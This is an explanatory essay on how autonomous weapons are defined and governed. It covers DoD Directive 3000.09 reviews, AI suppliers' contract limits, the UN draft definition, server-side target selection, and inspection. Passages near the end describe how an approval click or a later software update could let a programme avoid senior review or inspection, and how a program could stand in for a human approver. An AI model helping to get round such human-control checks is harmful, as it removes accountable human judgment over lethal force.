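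For version B, the division is fairly clear: people choose the type of target and the limits, and the software picks the individual radar.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify their targets. To work out who must do this, Sari divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and identifying the actual person or object to be attacked. Because the duty concerns an actual person or object, Sari concludes that nobody can complete it when activating a weapon that has not yet found its target. The Red Cross, by contrast, wants the commander to make the legal assessment before launch.

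With the radar hunter, the staff can do much of the legal classification on the ground, since a military radar is military by nature, but the individual radar is unknown until the seeker finds it. If Sari is right, some checking remains to be done in flight, and in version A only the munition could do it. The choice is then either to let a machine carry out part of a duty that the law places on people or to restrict the mission until too little remains to be checked to matter much. The Red Cross would restrict the mission.

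### Judgment, review and exemptions

The directive's main requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Tan notes that in 2016 American diplomats called the phrase deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment.

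Judgment is also a looser standard than control. An officer who thinks carefully about when, where and why to launch version A has exercised judgment, even though nobody can influence the munition afterwards. The standard satisfies people who regard the weapon as a subordinate, but not those who want a person to judge each attack.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines weapons that need no further intervention and explains how to get them approved. The official also says that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, which fits the directive much better.

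Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined first by the official in charge of research and then by the one in charge of acquisition. They must verify, among other things, that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment
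- the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator
- the design and the plan for using it take account of risks to anything that isn't a target
- tests include an enemy who tries to interfere
- trained operators can understand the displays and switch functions off
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against incoming objects, an exemption that probably covers the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. The directive does not cover mines. Version B is not exempt because it goes out to attack, so it needs both approvals unless the deputy secretary of defense waives them for "urgent military need".

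Outsiders can't tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, which could mean that no programme qualified or that any qualifying programmes received waivers. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Tan reads the directive as meaning that the United States doesn't currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but acknowledges that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying them. The inference seems weak, because the directive sets out how to get permission for such weapons rather than prohibiting them.

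The text may soon change. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to use.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Such a rule governs the use of force itself, so it does not have to define where the weapon ends and the network begins. However, "ultimate" responsibility could belong to a general who approved a search area and never heard about the strike.

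### Cloud and edge

AI companies can set their own limits when they sell to armed forces, and in early 2026 two of them handled this differently. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action, which the magazine calls unprecedented, against the company.

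The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command already govern how it uses force, and it doesn't want a supplier to be able to withdraw a tool that troops depend on. The AI companies, including Anthropic, don't oppose lethal autonomous weapons altogether but think the systems aren't ready, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

The Atlantic reported a proposed compromise that would have kept the AI in the cloud and out of the weapon. Cloud computing runs in remote data centres, while edge computing runs on or near the weapon. Anthropic reportedly answered that cloud and edge form a gradient. OpenAI did accept cloud-only terms for its own models.

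The compromise makes some sense. A munition that depends on a remote model can't use it to choose targets once the link fails or is jammed. A data centre can also keep records that survive the explosion, and one server is easier to shut down than a hundred munitions in flight.

But distance doesn't put a person into the decision. Suppose the munition flies at 180 km/h, or 50 metres a second, and a server 3,000 km away chooses its target. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so a message needs

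2 × 3,000 / 200,000 = 0.03 seconds

to get there and back, during which the munition moves a metre and a half. Through a satellite in a high, fixed orbit the round trip takes about half a second, or 25 metres. Even if the model then needs a whole second to compare the signal with the target profile, a data centre on another continent can choose the radar in time without anybody touching a key.

The boundary of the cloud is also unclear. The model could run on the munition, on a relay drone nearby, on a computer in a truck at brigade headquarters, in a regional military data centre or in a commercial one in Virginia. A contract could draw the line between any two of these. Most engineers would call the truck's computer part of the edge, but it is outside the weapon, so a clause that only keeps the model off the munition would allow the model to run there.

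A contract term that limits a model to the cloud may also restrict an army little. Sari points out that an autonomous weapon can carry far less processing power than a headquarters has. The largest models will therefore tend to run elsewhere even if no contract requires it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also lists human responsibility for the use of force among the company's most important safety principles, and the company uses classifiers, programs that screen what a model is asked and what it answers. Transformer reports that a source told The Verge the classifiers couldn't confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and wouldn't be allowed to block an action the government had determined to be legal. Altman also reportedly told staff that OpenAI doesn't get to make operational decisions. A classifier works from text and images, so it can't tell whether an officer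 or a script typed "approved by the duty officer".

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position in the argument policy for all suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier might still negotiate a limit in its contract, but it could hardly keep the means to enforce that limit during a war. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct what they do, and under these rules that would be the government.

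### The draft definition in Geneva

The UN talks have moved towards a broader description of the weapon. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Together these can carry out the whole sequence, from identifying a target to attacking it, "without intervention by a human operating the system". This wording can include a server. France's 2016 definition required the weapon to have no link to its chain of command, which would exclude almost anything on a network.

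How much of the network counts as part of the weapon depends on what "functionally integrated" means. Sari finds broad agreement among armed forces and scholars that a weapon system is the weapon plus whatever is directly necessary for it to operate, such as sensors, launchers, control equipment and communications links. One test is whether the weapon still works without a given component. A server that picks the target is part of the weapon because the munition is useless without it. The weapon would probably still work without a weather satellite, so the satellite would not be part of it.

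Under this test, the parts of the network that restrain version B would, oddly, seem to lie outside the weapon, because B can still find and destroy a radar without the abort link or updates to the no-strike list. Danish and Australian guidance could avoid this result because it counts the equipment a weapon needs to function *as intended* as part of the weapon. If commanders intend to be able to stop B, the abort link is part of it. Drafters who want a rule to cover the means of control would do well to state this explicitly.

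CSIS wants the Pentagon to broaden its definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is built into a munition or runs as the software that commands one. That would settle whether software on a server can count as a weapon. But the think tank also writes that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, a much larger category that would include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. CSIS also wants the United States to adopt autonomous systems faster, so people who favor a broad definition don't necessarily want more restraint.

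The UN draft doesn't bind anyone yet. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* had called for a legally binding instrument by 2026. Instead, on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to produce a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

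The states that want a treaty therefore have a mandate to draft a text, but no promise that it will become a treaty. The experts work by consensus, so any single government can hold up the text. Supporters may have to choose between weak rules that the main military powers accept and stronger ones that those powers don't join, as the United States and Russia didn't join the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The definition is one place where an opponent can weaken the rules without appearing to, because removing "functionally integrated technological components" would look like a technical edit.

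### Moving the choice to a server

Suppose engineers rebuild version B so that the munition sends what its seeker detects to a server 3,000 km away. The server compares this data with the target profile and sends back an order to attack. In one arrangement, nobody approves the order. In another, the server proposes the radar as a target, and an officer has to click to approve it before the munition attacks.

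| Rule | The munition chooses | The server chooses, nobody approves | The server proposes, an officer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, two senior approvals | The same if the server is part of the weapon system, otherwise unclear | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Contract that bans use in fully autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the clause concerns what the model does | Allowed |
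| Cloud-only contract | Forbidden | Allowed, unless another clause prevents it | Allowed |
| "Any lawful use" contract | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| UN draft definition | Covered | Covered if the server is "functionally integrated" | Probably not covered |

The directive's answer in the middle column is unclear because the munition would fit neither definition if a lawyer treated it alone as the weapon system. It wouldn't be autonomous, because it no longer selects targets. It wouldn't be semi-autonomous either, because that requires a human operator to have selected the target, and here a server did. The directive might not cover the server on its own either, since it doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems.

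The sensible reading is that the munition and the server form one weapon system. The directive already covers weapons that defend a base remotely over a network, so a weapon system need not be a single machine. This reading matters when software is updated, because an approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms take it outside what the officials approved. If the server is part of the weapon, replacing the model that chooses targets could trigger that review. Otherwise, the munition could go through both approvals and then start attacking different things after an update in a data centre, with no change to the munition itself.

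Moving the choice of target to the server clearly changes the outcome only under the cloud-only contract. Its clause would then permit the same software to choose the same radar with no more human involvement than before.

The officer's click affects how the weapon is classified more than the 3,000 km does. It exempts the weapon from the directive's senior review, probably takes it outside the UN definition, and satisfies a supplier who objects only to full autonomy. Yet an officer with a few seconds and no independent evidence may add almost nothing to the decision, as the accounts of target lists in Gaza suggest. The directive does require that "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets, and a strict official could decide that a reflexive click isn't control. But it doesn't set a minimum for how much time or evidence the operator must have, so a programme could try to avoid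 the review by adding such a click.

### What an inspector could check

Suppose a treaty banned radar hunters that choose their own targets over land, and an inspector came to examine version B. The inspector would find the same seeker, processor, radio and warhead whether or not an officer had to approve each attack. The difference might be one line of software, which the inspector could not detect by taking a physical sample, as at a chemical plant. For good safety reasons, the directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, but they could use the same ability to remove the approval step an hour after the inspector left.

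Physical inspection is better at showing that control is missing than that it is present. If a munition has no receiver, nobody can abort its attack, and no software update will change that. A working receiver shows only that someone could send an order. The size of the fuel tank also limits how long the munition can search, which would help to enforce the limits on duration that the Red Cross recommends. However, the search area is stored as a few numbers in memory, so physical inspection cannot confirm it.

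Some limits on a weapon are easier to verify when a server chooses the targets. If the munition's processor plainly couldn't match signals to a profile by itself, the inspector could conclude that the munition can't choose a target after losing its link. A cloud-only clause is attractive partly because an inspector can check whether the model is on the munition. But the inspector would still have to visit the data centre to learn whether a person approves the server's choices, and few governments would let a foreigner read the software that picks their targets.

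An inspector might learn more from the records than from the hardware. A server could log each proposal, the evidence behind it and the time of approval, and add to every entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry would then make all the later codes wrong. If the government gave the inspector the latest code every evening, it couldn't later change that day's records undetected. It could still have a program approve the proposals instead of a person, or run a second, undeclared server.

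Such a log would again be better at exposing failures. If one officer's account approved 1,000 targets in an hour, the officer had 3.6 seconds for each, which is too little for a review. If it approved ten, the officer had time to think, but the log can't show whether they read the evidence.

People inside a country who have the right clearances can check more than a foreign inspector could. Under the directive, Pentagon acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. Those documents would show how a programme classified a munition whose targets come from a server. Congress also requires notice of any waiver and any change to the directive, and an annual report until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. A committee could compare the report with the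 exemptions and ask about any munition that appears in neither.
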